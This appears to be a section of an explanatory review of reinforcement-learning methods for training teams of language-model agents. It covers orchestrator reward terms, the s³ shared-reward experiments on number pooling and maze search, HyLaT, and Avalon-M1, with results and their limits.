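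The orchestrator still has to discover that delegating is useful. Early in training it may settle into doing everything itself, which the researchers call serial collapse. They therefore add two terms to the reward for the task:

reward = task result + λ₁ × (reward for creating sub-agents) + λ₂ × (share of sub-tasks completed).

The first extra term encourages the orchestrator to try working in parallel. On its own, it would also encourage creating pointless sub-agents, so the second term rewards jobs that the sub-agents finish. λ₁ and λ₂ gradually fall to zero during training, so only the task result counts by the end.

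They also limit the number of critical steps, which measures how long the team takes. Each stage's count is the orchestrator's own steps plus those of the slowest sub-agent. Suppose the orchestrator uses one step to create three sub-agents, which take 10, 12 and 30 steps. The team does 53 steps of work, but only 31 are critical. Splitting the longest job into two equal halves would reduce the critical steps to 16, but adding a fourth sub-agent with a trivial job would not reduce them.

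On tasks that involved finding many separate items, the team worked up to 4.5 times faster than a single agent. Its F1 score, which combines the accuracy and completeness of the items found, rose from 72.8% to 79.0%. But a limit on critical steps lets a team do far more total work than one agent in the same time. These results are therefore good evidence that the orchestrator learned to save time, but weaker evidence that teamwork beats the same amount of independent work.

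Kimi K2.5 avoids the hardest parts of multi-agent training by training only the agent that assigns jobs and keeping the workers frozen. SALT, the method for delivery vans, does the reverse, training the workers and using a fixed algorithm to assign jobs. The drawback of Kimi K2.5's approach is that the frozen workers cannot learn to write more useful reports or to warn each other about dead ends.

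Moonshot released a successor in April 2026. Moonshot AI's *K2.6 Agent Swarm [Beta]* gives its limit as 300 sub-agents and describes tasks with over 4,000 tool calls. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) treats those figures as evidence of what Moonshot can run, not of how it trained the model. Kimi K2.5 was the only public industrial system in that review whose developer had disclosed training the orchestrator with reinforcement learning. The launch post for the next model, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), describes an astronomy project with more than 20 sub-agents but does not explain how the company trained them.

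*E³-Orch* (2026) also keeps the workers fixed. It tries several decisions from the same point in a task and compares the results, which gives the orchestrator clearer feedback on each decision. Its reward covers the quality of the result, the cost and whether the plan was complete enough to carry out.

### Training the whole team with s³

In Jha and colleagues' method, s³, a team consists of copies of one small language model, and all of them learn. Each agent works on its own copy of the task and cannot see the others' reasoning. It can message one teammate or all of them, and it decides when to write and when to read. The agents work at the same time, without a coordinator, fixed roles or fixed turns.

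The whole team receives one reward. A team that fails gets 0, and a team in which at least one agent succeeds gets

1 − 0.25 × (share of the team's token allowance used).

A successful team that uses half its tokens gets a reward of 0.875. The token penalty discourages unnecessary messages, but a team that succeeds always earns more than one that fails.

The method does not try to work out what each agent contributed. Instead, eight separate teams attempt the same problem, and s³ compares them:

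advantage = (team's reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

Suppose two of the eight teams succeed, and ignore the cost of tokens. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the successful teams have an advantage of 1.73 and the others have −0.58. Every token that a team's members wrote receives that team's advantage, so an agent that did nothing useful in a successful team gets as much credit as the one that solved the problem. But over many comparisons, behaviour more common in successful teams becomes more likely.

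Jha and colleagues acknowledge that this signal becomes noisier as teams grow, as it does with any shared reward. They trained agents only in teams of four, then tested whether those agents could work in teams of up to 16. They did not test whether the method could train a team of 100.

#### Pooling numbers

In the first task, each agent receives a number between 1 and 99, and the team has to produce a sorted list of all the numbers. The sorting is easy, but no agent can sort the full list until it has heard from all the others. The researchers used a model with 600 million weights.

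Teams of four succeeded 2% of the time before training and 93% after 200 updates. A version that imitated successful teams instead of learning from rewards reached 35%. Early in training, about half of the teams had an agent that never shared its number. By the end, about 80% of the teams followed an efficient routine in which every agent sent its number to all the others once. Nobody required this routine, although the prompt included an example of such a message.

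When Jha and colleagues rewarded each agent only for its own answer, success reached 13%. Sending a number helps an agent's teammates but not the agent itself, so many agents learned to wait for others to share first. Late in training, agents that never sent their number were on less successful teams, but they were right 5.6% of the time, compared with 1.8% for agents that sent it. The agents faced the same conflict between individual and group interest as contributors to a common fund, and the shared reward removed it.

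The trained agents then worked in larger teams without further training. With eight agents, s³ succeeded about 55% of the time, compared with about 2% for the version trained by imitation. It still led by 18 percentage points with 12 agents, but every method performed poorly with 16.

The decline was faster than a constant q would predict. If one agent did all the collecting, 93% success with four agents would mean that each transfer worked about 98% of the time. At that rate, eight agents would succeed about 85% of the time, rather than the observed 55%. Each transfer probably became less reliable as the teams grew beyond the size used in training. An agent in a team of four can face eight combinations of teammates who have and have not reported, while an agent in a team of 16 can face 32,768. The agent therefore needs a general rule, such as waiting until it has heard from everyone, but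 in training it never had to apply that rule to more than three teammates.

Shorter messages could leave agents more room for their own work. In *HyLaT*, Mou, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained agents to send conclusions as text and explanations as lists of numbers taken from inside the network. These agents produced 72 tokens per question, compared with 505 for agents trained to communicate only in text, and their average accuracy was only slightly lower (57.8% versus 58.4%). But the main experiments used a small model from 2024, with two agents trained together and three tested, so they provide little evidence about large teams.

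#### Dividing a search

In the second task, the agents explore identical copies of a maze with 391 rooms, and the team succeeds as soon as one agent finds the exit. A team of N agents gets N attempts even if its members never cooperate, so the fair comparison is with N agents working alone. Jha and colleagues trained a single agent on the same problems, with the same number of attempts per update and the same token allowance per agent. They then ran N copies of it and counted a success if any copy found the exit. The team agents and the solo agent both used a model with 1.7 billion weights and first learned from scripted examples.

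| Agents | s³ | Lead over independent agents, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Trained in a team but working alone | −8.3 |
| 2 | Smaller team than in training | +4.7 |
| 4 | Same size as in training | +9.4 |
| 6 | Larger team | +7.3 |
| 8 | Larger team | +0.5 |
| 12 | Larger team | −1.6 |
| 16 | Larger team | 0.0 |

With four agents, s³ found the exit 89.6% of the time, compared with 80.2% for the independent agents. After correction for multiple comparisons, this lead was not statistically significant, but the lead with six agents was. With eight or more agents, the independent agents found almost every exit, which left little room for improvement. Communication reduced the number of agents needed in this task, since four agents that communicated did nearly as well as six that did not.

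The agents' messages were mostly claims ("I'm checking this branch") and reports that a branch was empty. These messages helped the agents search different branches, but they also spread mistakes. Teams in which an agent read a false report about the branch containing the exit succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 89% for other teams.

Much of the skill came from the scripted examples, which already included useful messages. Teams that had seen only the examples succeeded 84.9% of the time, and reinforcement learning added 4.7 percentage points. Without the examples, trained teams of four succeeded only 13.5% of the time, no better than independent agents. Individual rewards worked as well as the shared reward, because a report from a teammate helps an agent find the exit itself. The main evidence for a shared team reward therefore comes from the pooling task.

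The study used two artificial tasks and one training run for each version, so repeating it could change some of the results. Still, it is unusually direct evidence that language-model agents can learn to cooperate, and that a shared reward can matter a great deal when the agents have different information.

#### Avalon-M1

Zarov and colleagues trained Avalon-M1 on a shared reward, using larger teams and a much larger model, with 120 billion weights. Jha and colleagues, whose own work competes with it, describe how it differs from s³. A "CEO" agent designs the organisation, hires up to eight specialists, writes their roles and can fire them. The agents share files and can read everything their teammates have written, so some of the benefit may come from one agent seeing all the work.

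The training also favours large teams, because it adds up rewards over all the agents and penalises a CEO that hires fewer agents than its budget allows. The fact that Avalon-M1 learned to run teams of nine is therefore weak evidence that nine agents work better than three.

When Zarov and colleagues gave a single agent the same number of tokens as Avalon-M1 and let it reason for longer, it recovered about three fifths of Avalon-M1's gain. The remaining two fifths could come from teamwork or from Avalon-M1's additional training on the tasks, which the single agent did not receive.
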